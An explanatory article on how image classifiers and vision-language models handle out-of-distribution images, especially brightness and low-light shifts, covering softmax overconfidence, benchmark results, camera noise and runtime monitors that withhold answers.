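# Out-of-distribution images and neural networks: brightness shifts, operating limits and when a vision system should refuse to answer

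## What does it mean for an image to fall outside a network's training?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, or class, from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers supply thousands of pictures labeled with the correct class, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is unlike those the source of the training pictures would produce. The network still assigns such an image a class, but that answer may be worthless.

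Night photographs are a simple example of images that fall outside the training of a network that has learned only from daylight ones. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) assembled photographs of ten common kinds of object, with 1,000 daylight pictures of each for training and separate day and night pictures for testing. In *IA-CLAHE*, Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues (2026) used a standard network, ResNet-18, trained on the daylight pictures alone. It classified 81.2 per cent of new daylight pictures correctly and 50.1 per cent of the night ones. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent, so much of what the network had learned still worked at night. The night pictures also show different objects and scenes, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. The network gave every night picture one of its ten class names, and the name alone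 did not show whether the answer was right.

### From pixels to a class name

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a university lecture, gives the example of a cat picture that is 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so the picture contains 1.44 million numbers. Each number ranges from 0, which is dark, to 255. Dimming the picture lowers nearly all of them, although the cat has not changed.

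The network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. The lecture's smallest example has a grey picture of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has its own weight for every pixel, plus a constant. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score, calculated the same way, is −96.8 and the ship score is a little over 60, so the answer is "dog". A deep network such as ResNet-18 uses many layers of arithmetic to get from the pixels to the logits, but it also produces one logit per class.

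Logits can be negative and can be of any size, which makes them awkward to read. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class j is:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works this out for a picture with three possible classes:

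| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

The network's answer is "chicken", because chicken had the largest logit and softmax keeps the logits in the same order. The highest probability, here 0.69, is the network's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability.

### Why there is no "none of these"

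The design assumes, as Dive into Deep Learning states, that each picture belongs to exactly one of the listed classes. The probabilities must sum to one, so the formula divides 100 per cent among cat, chicken and dog even when the picture shows a lorry.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Subtracting 100 from each of the three logits in the table leaves the probabilities at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. An image that scores badly on every class can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well on its best class. Equal logits come closest to a blank answer, giving each of three classes a probability of one third, but the usual rule still picks one of them.

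In the four-pixel example, the network labels an all-black picture "dog" with 88 per cent confidence, although the picture contains no information about any animal or ship. Every pixel is 0, so every product of a weight and a pixel is also 0, and only the three constants remain: 1.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.2 for ship. Softmax turns these into 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01.

Full-sized networks do much the same. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) tried a few odd pictures on VGG19, a network trained on a thousand classes of everyday things. It labelled a completely black picture "web site" and random noise "tennis ball". It correctly labelled one photograph "ski", but changed the label to "shovel" when the photograph was turned upside down. A handful of chosen pictures cannot establish how often such mislabelling happens in use, but the formula guarantees that the network will always output some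 class name.

A designer might add an extra class for everything else, but the network would have to learn it from examples, so it would cover only the strange pictures that somebody had thought to collect. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) write in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the root difficulty of the field is that nobody can model all the unknown kinds of input in advance. A designer can also add a rule, outside the network, to distrust any answer whose confidence is below a threshold that a person chooses. This helps only if confidence falls when the answers go wrong.

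### What a test score is evidence for

Training images come from particular cameras, places and times of day. The training distribution is the range of images these conditions produce and how often each kind appears. A collection of holiday photos, for example, might hold thousands of sunlit scenes, a few dozen at dusk and hardly any at midnight.

Developers normally keep some pictures out of training and measure the finished network's accuracy on them. As Salehi and colleagues note, this usually involves a closed-set assumption that the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Sun and Lampert say that in a useful test, the pictures must be new to the network and reflect the situation in which people will use it. The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is a prediction about future use, which can turn out to be wrong even if the network doesn't change.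 Like an opinion poll, a test score supports conclusions about the population that was sampled and is weak evidence about any other.

An unrepresentative test can even lead to choosing the wrong network. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that detect whether a trail camera has caught an animal. One was trained only on day pictures, the other on day and night pictures. On a test set of 864 day pictures and 100 night pictures, the day-only network had the higher F1 score, 0.705 against 0.694. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed animals and false alarms. On the night pictures, however, the day-only network scored just 0.073, against 0.445 for the other network. When the test set included more real night pictures, the network trained on both kinds scored higher overall.

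Most night pictures from these cameras are grey infrared images, so they differ from daytime pictures in more than brightness. Hashemi and colleagues found the same reversal, by smaller margins, with driving photographs, which stay in colour after dark.

### A dark cat and an unlisted frog

An image can be unfamiliar in two quite different ways, and the difference decides whether a better network could have got it right.

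In a covariate shift, the look of the images changes but the correct answers do not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. If x is the image and y is its class, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Dark images become more common, but the probability that a given image shows a cat does not change. The correct answer is still one of the classes the network can choose from, and a person with good eyesight can often give it.

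A new-class input shows something that belongs to none of the classes the network can choose from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. Both possible answers are wrong, and more training on cats and dogs cannot help. The only good outcome is for the system to give no answer. Many papers, including the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), call this semantic shift.

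Brightness shifts are the same kind of change as the dark cat, because dimming the light does not change what is in front of the camera. The distinction breaks down when so little light remains that the image no longer records the object. It is still a cat, but nobody could tell from the image. Guérin and colleagues raise the same problem with too much light, using a picture of a dog brightened so heavily that they ask whether it should still be labelled "dog".

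Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on the task. For a network that sorts photographs into "day" and "night", brightness helps determine the correct label.

Researchers disagree on how much the term "out-of-distribution" should cover. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on a method for detecting such inputs, follows a common convention under which only new classes count. Images with unusual lighting or style remain "in-distribution" because the classifier ought to handle them. Hodge and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, count both new classes and these unusual images. The narrow convention makes experiments tidier, since a frog is clearly a new class for a network trained on cats and dogs. But testing a detector only on new classes provides no evidence of how it handles dark images, and misreading a dark road is dangerous for a car even if the classifier ought to have handled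 the image.

The wide convention is hard to apply to brightness, which changes by degrees. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small test pictures in steps. After the first step, a network's accuracy was still about 80 per cent, down from about 94 per cent. They see no principled point at which the brightened pictures become out of distribution, and they argue that a safety engineer should instead ask whether a particular network gets a particular image right. They call the set of inputs that a model answers correctly its scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, relaxes this definition to the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

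A network's scope overlaps with its training distribution, but the two are not the same. Among the pictures that Guérin and colleagues print, the network classifies a cat correctly even at the strongest brightening but misclassifies an unaltered frog, although frogs were among the classes it had learned. Unfamiliarity is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the network will get an image wrong.

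### The problem as a safety problem

Statisticians had studied shifts between training data and later data for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "distributional shift" as one of five ways machine learning could cause accidents. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot that learns its methods on factory floors and then uses the same harsh materials in an office. Some of the researchers had also seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy speech, often with high confidence in the wrong result.

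*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sets two goals for a system that meets new conditions. The system should often perform well, and when it performs badly, this should be detectable so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper cautions against relying on the covariate-shift assumption, which is that the right answer for a given image stays the same when the mix of images changes. A deployed system receives images without labels, so it can't check this assumption, and it can fail silently if the assumption is false. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) connects the two subjects more systematically by pairing particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

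An operating limit is a stated boundary on the conditions in which a system has been shown to work well enough, such as a minimum light level. The designers of a self-driving car write such limits into its operational design domain, and Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that any safety guarantee holds outside it.

To refuse is to withhold the answer and pass the case to a fallback, such as a person, another sensor or a safe manoeuvre. Softmax always produces a class, so the decision to refuse has to come from another part of the system.

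That part is often a runtime monitor, which checks each input or answer during use and can reject it. Its developers seldom have examples of the inputs it will need to reject. In most recent research, according to Guérin and colleagues, they must build it from the network's own training images, which show only what familiar inputs look like.

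## What happens to a network's answers when images get darker or brighter?

Small changes in brightness usually reduce a vision network's accuracy only slightly, but large changes can remove most of its advantage over guessing without the image. The size of change that seriously reduces accuracy differs between networks, and recent models can handle much larger changes than those from 2017. However, most of the evidence comes from well-lit photographs whose pixel values researchers changed, and a photograph taken in real darkness is harder to interpret than one dimmed afterwards.

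### Steering networks on altered road images

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave two versions of one road image to a network based on DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. For the first version, the network correctly predicted a left turn. For the second, which was slightly darker, it predicted a right turn, towards the guardrail. The caption says that the car "crashes into the guardrail", but the network was only making predictions from still images, not driving a car.

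The program DeepXplore found this pair. It gives the same image to several networks trained for the same job and looks for disagreements, because when two networks steer in opposite directions, at least one is probably wrong. This way, people don't have to label every test image. Pei and colleagues trained three variants of DAVE-2 on driving footage from Udacity, an online teaching company. The program calculates how changing the pixels would affect each network's output, then changes the image to make the outputs differ more. In the lighting tests, it could only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount. Starting from 2,000 images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each steering network.

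Those counts show that a deliberate search finds failures easily. They do not measure how often the networks fail at an ordinary dusk, because the program searched specifically for brightness levels at which they failed.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used a different check in a program called DeepTest. They reasoned that a car should steer much the same way along a stretch of road whatever the lighting, so comparing one network's answers before and after a change is enough to reveal an error. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition. An answer counted as an error if its squared distance from the human-labelled steering angle was more than five times the network's average squared error on the original images.

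DeepTest's brightness tests added between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, so they only made the road images brighter. The paper reported 97 errors for Chauffeur, 32 for Epoch and 15 for Rambo. Rambo's low count may be partly due to its input, which is the difference between consecutive video frames. Adding the same number to every frame leaves these differences unchanged, except where pixel values are capped at 255.

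Tian and colleagues also left out any setting that raised a network's average error by more than a small margin, so the errors they counted come from conditions in which the network still steered about as well as usual on average. They checked the reported errors by hand and judged 27 of the 330 from simple image changes, including blur, contrast and brightness, to be false alarms. As with DeepXplore, the networks were making predictions on recorded images, not driving a car.

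### Brightening by degrees

To measure how accuracy declines, researchers apply the same change to a whole test set and increase it in steps. Guérin and colleagues did this by brightening the small test pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would score 0.10. Their network was ResNet-34, a slightly deeper relative of the ResNet-18 network in the day-and-night test. Its accuracy fell from 0.937 at brightness factor 1 to 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4.

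Part of this decline comes from lost information. Common image software changes brightness by multiplying each pixel value by a factor, and it stores any result above 255 as 255. At factor 2, every value of 128 or more becomes 255, and at factor 4 every value of 64 or more does. Two neighbouring pixels of 100 and 200, which might mark the edge of a wing, both become 255 at factor 3, so the edge disappears and later processing cannot recover it.

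In the five pictures that Guérin and colleagues printed, the wrong answers favoured one class. Brightening led the network to label a truck, a ship and a dog as "plane". Photographs of aircraft often have pale, empty backgrounds, so the network may have been responding to the washed-out background, but so few pictures are not enough to be sure.

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, and degraded them in fifteen ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy file compression, each at five strengths. To score a network on one kind of damage, they add up its error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same total for AlexNet, an older network:

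corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

The mean corruption error is the average over all fifteen kinds of image damage, so a network can score well on it and still do badly on one kind.

One of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types, "brightness", makes pictures brighter, and none of the others simply darkens them. A good "brightness" score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence of how a network performs at dusk or night, and the same goes for results from DeepTest's additions and Guérin's factors. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) borrows several of ImageNet-C's corruption types, but its "brightness" test darkens the picture and a separate test called "brightness_up" brightens it. Darkness has been tested less than the label "brightness" suggests, and anyone comparing results has to check whether each test brightened or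 darkened the images.

### Why real darkness is more than smaller numbers

The simplest way to imitate darkness is to multiply every pixel value by a number between zero and one, but this leaves out the main difficulty of photographing in the dark, which is that the camera has very little light to measure.

A camera sensor works by collecting photons, the individual particles of light. They arrive at random, like raindrops on a paving stone, so two identical exposures of the same grey wall give slightly different counts. The counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the average count is N, the typical scatter around it (the standard deviation) is √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the measurement with its own scatter, is then:

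signal-to-noise ratio = N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a scatter of about 100, so its brightness is uncertain by 1 per cent. With 100 photons, the scatter is 10 and the uncertainty is 10 per cent.

Dividing the well-lit photograph by 100 in software reduces the signal from 10,000 to 100 and the noise from 100 to 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 100. The dimmed picture looks as dark as the one taken with a hundredth of the light, but its signal-to-noise ratio is ten times higher. Brightening a real night picture does not improve its ratio either, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same amount.

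The sensor's electronics also add read noise, which does not shrink as the light dims. If this noise has a standard deviation equivalent to 5 photons, the signal-to-noise ratio for N detected photons becomes N / √(N + 25). At 10,000 photons the difference is negligible. At 100 photons read noise lowers the ratio from 10 to 8.9, and at 10 photons it lowers the ratio from 3.2 to 1.7, so the signal is less than twice the noise.

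Most cameras also compensate for the dark by exposing for longer or amplifying the signal. A night photograph may therefore come out fairly bright but grainy, or blurred where something moved, so its average pixel value is a poor guide to how much light there was.

### Vision-language models in low light

Much recent testing uses vision-language models, which take an image and a written question as input and reply in text. Researchers usually give the model a fixed list of answers to choose from, so they can score its replies much as they would a classifier's.

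In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) built a low-light test that includes image noise. They started from 3,911 views of 52 indoor scenes and used rules to generate about 9,400 picture-question pairs, with questions such as whether the picture contains a cushion or what kind of room it shows. Guessing would score 33.35 per cent. They then darkened each picture to five levels, measured in photographic stops, where each stop halves the light.

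Stored pixel values are not proportional to light, so the calculation first converts them. It scales the pixel to run from 0 to 1, raises it to the power 2.2, reduces the light and then reverses the conversion. For a loss of s stops this comes to multiplying the stored value by 2^(−s/2.2), with these effects on a fairly bright pixel:

| Level | Stops lost | Light remaining | A pixel value of 200 becomes |
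|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 107 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 57 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 30 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 19 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 12 |

At L5, the range from 0 to 255 shrinks to between 0 and 15, so each colour has at most sixteen distinct values after rounding.

Each picture came in two versions, one only dimmed and one dimmed with simulated photon noise, read noise and other sensor errors. To see whether the second was realistic, Park and colleagues compared both methods with real pairs of bright and dark photographs from an indoor camera. Their measure of mismatch between simulated and real noise was 14.8 for simple dimming and 3.3 for the full simulation.

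The tests covered models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model, including GPT-4o, which was the most accurate, became less accurate as the pictures darkened, and accuracy fell further when the dimmed pictures were also noisy. At L4 and L5 some models scored around 30 to 35 per cent, about what guessing would give. At L5, where the pictures were nearly black, some scored below GPT-4 answering from the question alone, with no picture. A text-only model can use the fact that some answers are common in ordinary homes.

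Park and colleagues examined the errors of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, in more detail. At L5 it answered "living room" to 67.0 per cent of the questions about room type, although that was correct for 32.4 per cent. It answered "black" to 87.7 per cent of the questions about colour, although that was correct for 15.0 per cent. When asked whether an object was present, it missed 89.36 per cent of the objects that were there and wrongly reported only 4.96 per cent of those that were absent. Missing an object is the worse error for a robot that has to avoid obstacles.

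In a second experiment, Park and colleagues darkened the pictures in an existing test, and people's scores fell more than GPT-4o's. The test has free-form answers, which a language model marks against a reference answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0 per cent on the originals to 66.8 per cent at L4, while the human score fell from 85.1 to 50.7 per cent. The model may be able to use small differences between pixel values that a person cannot see. It may also be able to guess many of the answers from the question alone, as GPT-4 did in the main test. The reported scores do not distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o sees dark images better than people do.

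#### Brightening the picture before the model sees it

Park and colleagues tried repairing the noisy pictures before giving them to the vision-language models. They used low-light enhancement programs, which are networks trained to brighten dark photographs and clean up the noise. Enhancement clearly raised accuracy at L4 and L5 but lowered it at the moderate levels, L1 to L3, and it never restored the accuracy the models had on well-lit pictures.

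They suggest that the enhancers may suit only certain degrees of darkness. At L1 a picture still has a quarter of its light and the model can read most of it without help, so an enhancer has little to recover and can still introduce distortions. At L5 so little of the picture is readable that distortions do little further harm. A system that enhanced every picture would do better in deep darkness but worse at dusk, which a car or a household robot may well meet more often.

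Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tried a more selective approach, with modest gains. Their program first identifies the fault in a picture, such as underexposure or glare, and applies a correction meant for it. It then gives the model both the original and the corrected picture, so the model can still use the original if the correction is bad.

### Larger changes and newer models

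Saxena and colleagues tested darkening and brightening alongside 47 other kinds of image change. Their main comparison covers nine vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from university and professional subjects.

The darkening test multiplied the brightness by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. On MMBench, the first two settings barely changed scores. The strongest, which turns a pixel value of 200 into 20, lowered them by an average of 1.6 percentage points. A mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels and is barely visible to a person, lowered them by 8.1 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are far more sensitive to disturbed shapes and edges than to changes in tone.

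That result seems hard to reconcile with DarkQA, because L4 also darkens the same pixel to about 20. The two scores are not directly comparable, since the questions and most of the models differ. But the darkening in VLM-RobustBench adds no noise, and noise alone can lower scores on that benchmark. Its strongest "shot noise" setting, which imitates photon noise without darkening the picture, lowered MMBench scores by 5.1 points for the Qwen models, 5.6 for the Molmo models, 12.4 for the InternVL models and 12.9 for Gemma. For these models, the noise in a night photograph is likely to be a bigger problem than its low pixel values.

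Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without the images. Scores fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, because the models could answer many of the MMMU-Pro questions from the text. This control matters when judging robustness, because a model that hardly uses the image will appear robust to any damage to it.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, included the same control in tests of a much larger system. They connected GLM-5.3, a language model that cannot take images by itself, to an existing vision network through a small adapter, and trained only the adapter. On all 1,730 questions of their MMMU-Pro test, the system scored 62.89 per cent with the pictures and 41.85 per cent without them. The difference of 21.04 points (95 per cent confidence interval 18.50 to 23.64) shows that the system used the pictures.

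They then multiplied the pictures' brightness by factors from 1.10 to 12:

| Brightness factor | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1,730 | −0.29 | −2.25 to 1.68 |
| 1.25 | 1,730 | −0.17 | −2.02 to 1.73 |
| 1.50 | 1,730 | −0.69 | −2.66 to 1.27 |
| 3 | 180 | +1.11 | −4.44 to 6.67 |
| 6 | 180 | −11.67 | −17.78 to −5.56 |
| 12 | 1,550 | −17.48 | −20.32 to −14.58 |

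For the three mildest factors, the intervals include zero and make a loss of more than about 2.7 points unlikely. The result at factor 3, based on 180 questions, is much less certain and is compatible with a loss of four points. The loss becomes clear somewhere between factors 3 and 6.

Lee and colleagues used the set of 180 questions to choose which severe levels to test further. Picking the worst results from a small sample tends to exaggerate them, so they measured factor 12 again on the 1,550 questions they had not used for choosing. The loss persisted, with accuracy at 45.23 per cent, not far above the score with no picture. They did not retest factor 6 in this way.

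GLM-5.3 may tolerate brightening partly because of the kind of pictures in MMMU-Pro. Multiplying pixel values by 12 leaves a black line black, and a white page is already at the maximum value, so a printed diagram can stay readable after brightening that would erase a face or a road. All of these tests brightened the pictures, so they provide no evidence about how the system handles darker ones.

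### How far tolerance has grown

Accuracy figures from different tests are hard to compare, because losing ten points means more where the picture was worth only twenty. Saxena and colleagues deal with this by dividing the accuracy lost by the accuracy that the picture had added. They call the result the relative corruption error, and at 100 per cent the picture has become useless. The same calculation works for the older classifiers if guessing stands in for the score without a picture. The night result that Otsuka and colleagues obtained for ResNet-18 can go into the same table:

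| Network | Test pictures | Change | Points lost | Share of the picture's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 2 times brighter | 13.3 | 16% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 3 times brighter | 38.5 | 46% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 4 times brighter | 55.8 | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | Ten kinds of object | Real night | 31.1 | 44% |
| Nine vision-language models | MMBench | A tenth as bright, no noise | 1.6 | About 3% |
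| GLM-5.3 | MMMU-Pro | 3 times brighter | No clear loss | No clear loss |
| GLM-5.3 | MMMU-Pro | 6 times brighter | 11.7 | About 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | MMMU-Pro | 12 times brighter | 17.5 | About 83% |

Tripling the brightness removed nearly half of the benefit ResNet-34 got from seeing the image, but had no clear effect on GLM-5.3. Part of this difference comes from the images, because CIFAR-10's are tiny and have little detail to lose. Still, the difference is large, and the results for the nine smaller vision-language models fit the same pattern. None of these experiments isolates the cause. Newer models are larger and have learned from far more varied images, and either could help.

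This tolerance is limited, though. GLM-5.3 lost most of the benefit of its pictures at factor 12, and the models in DarkQA did no better than guessing in deep, noisy darkness. Newer models also do badly in tests closer to real scenes. Wu and colleagues edited pictures to make them physically harder to read and asked the same questions before and after. The accuracy of Qwen3.6, the best of the five model families in that comparison, dropped from 64.3 to 40.1 per cent. The edits included reflective materials, odd viewpoints and cluttered arrangements as well as difficult lighting, so the share of the drop due to lighting is unknown. Two other families lost less than a point, but they had scored only 10 and 12 per cent on the unedited pictures, which left little room for a drop.

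A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. When Saxena and colleagues darkened the MMBench pictures to a tenth of their brightness, between 2.5 and 6.6 per cent of all answers, depending on the model, went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on average because other answers went from wrong to right. In a system that acts on each answer, those corrections do not make up for the new errors. The network's confidence in a newly wrong answer can also stay high.

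## Why can a network be confident in a wrong answer?

Softmax gives high confidence whenever one logit is much larger than the rest, whether or not the image resembles the training images. Darkening an image or making its pixel values very large can produce such a logit. Networks are less confident on many other unfamiliar images, but often still too confident.

### What darkening does to the logits

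Suppose we multiply every pixel value in an image x by a positive number a. If a = 0.25, each pixel keeps a quarter of its value. Many image networks, including the ResNets in the earlier tests, are ReLU networks. Each layer calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Most layers also add constants, called bias terms, like the three in the four-pixel example.

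Without bias terms, darkening cannot change the answer. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, prove this layer by layer. Multiplying all the inputs of a weighted sum by a multiplies the sum by a. ReLU preserves the factor, because max(0, a·t) = a·max(0, t) when a is positive. The factor therefore passes through every layer to the logits:

z(a·x) = a·z(x)

Suppose the logits at full brightness are 4, 1 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 0.94. At a = 0.25 they are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.54. Multiplying the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the first class always ranks highest, but its probability approaches one third as the image goes black.

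Bias terms change this. Suppose they add 3 to the third logit, so that the logits are a·(4, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 3):

| a | Logits | Probability of first class | Probability of third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 3 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 3, 0.75, 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 3 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 3 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

If the first class is correct, the network is right at full brightness with confidence 0.71 and wrong at quarter brightness with confidence 0.83. A rule that accepted only answers above 0.8 would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. Confidence dips as the prediction changes from the first class to the third, then rises again as the picture loses its remaining content.

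A deep network has bias terms in many layers, so its logits follow a series of straight segments as *a* changes, rather than one line. As *a* approaches 0, the logits still approach those of a black picture, whatever the photograph originally showed.

Geng and colleagues trained networks with and without bias terms, then multiplied the test pictures by smaller and smaller factors. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 scored 75.4 per cent at full brightness, 47.3 per cent at a factor of 0.1 and 3.4 per cent at 0.025. The version without bias terms scored 73.8 per cent at every setting, down to a factor of 0.0001. Given a black picture, a network without bias terms assigns every class the same probability. All the standard networks they tried gave higher probabilities to particular classes. The bias was strong in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches.

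The 1.6-point loss at full brightness seems small, but the protection covers only an idealised kind of darkness. At a = 0.0001, even a white pixel falls from 255 to about 0.03, which an ordinary image file would round to 0. The network can still classify the picture only because the experiment kept fractional pixel values. Real night photographs are also noisy.

### Subtracting the training mean

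Developers seldom give a network raw pixel values. They usually first subtract the average value in the training pictures, m, and divide by the standard deviation, s. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a study of current vision networks such as DINOv3, uses the averages from ImageNet. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. A darkened pixel then enters the network as:

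(a·x − m) / s = a·(x / s) − m / s

The second term does not shrink as a falls. The first layer turns it into a constant that acts as a bias, so darkening the image can change the answer even in a network that has no bias terms of its own.

With ImageNet normalization, a fairly bright red value of 0.8 enters the network as 1.38. The same value dimmed to a quarter, 0.2, enters as −1.24, and a black pixel's red value enters as −2.12. A black picture is therefore a strong, uniform signal. A flat, slightly warm grey picture gives the network zeros, so fading a photograph towards that grey would shrink all its inputs in proportion.

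Many networks repeat the subtraction internally through batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets that subtracts averages recorded during training from the values inside a layer. Geng and colleagues show that this also breaks the scaling rule, so they had to leave it out of their bias-free ResNets.

### Far from the training data

When a is very large, by contrast, the probability of the first class approaches 1. In the worked example, a = 2 gives logits of 8, 2 and 3 and raises that probability to 0.99. At a = 3 it reaches 0.9998, because the constant 3 hardly matters beside logits that keep growing.

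Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost all ReLU networks behave this way. Their proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

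Now multiply an image by larger and larger factors, which moves it along a straight line, or ray, away from the all-zero input. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a last region for good. From there on, the logit of class k is:

z_k(a·x) = a·s_k + c_k

The slope s_k depends on the direction of the ray, and c_k is a constant. As a increases, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest slope and the other logits grows linearly with a, so softmax gives that class a probability that approaches one. Formally, for almost every x and any ε > 0, there is a factor a at which some class has a probability of at least 1 − ε.

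The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, because their scores could then stay tied however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues find such a tie hard to imagine in a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes share the steepest slope. The network must also be piecewise affine throughout, a condition broken by layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer separately for each image. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, so confidence cannot come arbitrarily close to one, although it can still reach 0.99.

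The theorem assumes that *a* can grow without limit, but pixel values in a photograph stop at 255, so no ordinary image lies arbitrarily far along a ray. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also does not describe darkening, in which *a* shrinks and the constant terms dominate.

In practice, though, the limit on pixel values gives little protection. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the images, and the digit network on 98.7 per cent. This is an experimental result for harsh, high-contrast noise and does not follow from the theorem.

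### Two ways to limit confidence

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues propose penalising the network's confidence on noise images during training. Half of the images in each training batch are noise, which they make by shuffling the pixels of real pictures or drawing values at random and then blurring the result. In the stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), a program first searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest confidence, and the penalty applies to that variant.

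They report the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, for which the lowest possible value is 0.1:

| Test pictures | Standard training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

ACET did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 8.4 per cent with the method and 8.9 per cent without it. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100, which consists of similar small photographs of other objects. Training a network to have low confidence on noise evidently does not lower its confidence on clear photographs of unfamiliar objects. The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. The median factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so high confidence was harder to reach but still possible.

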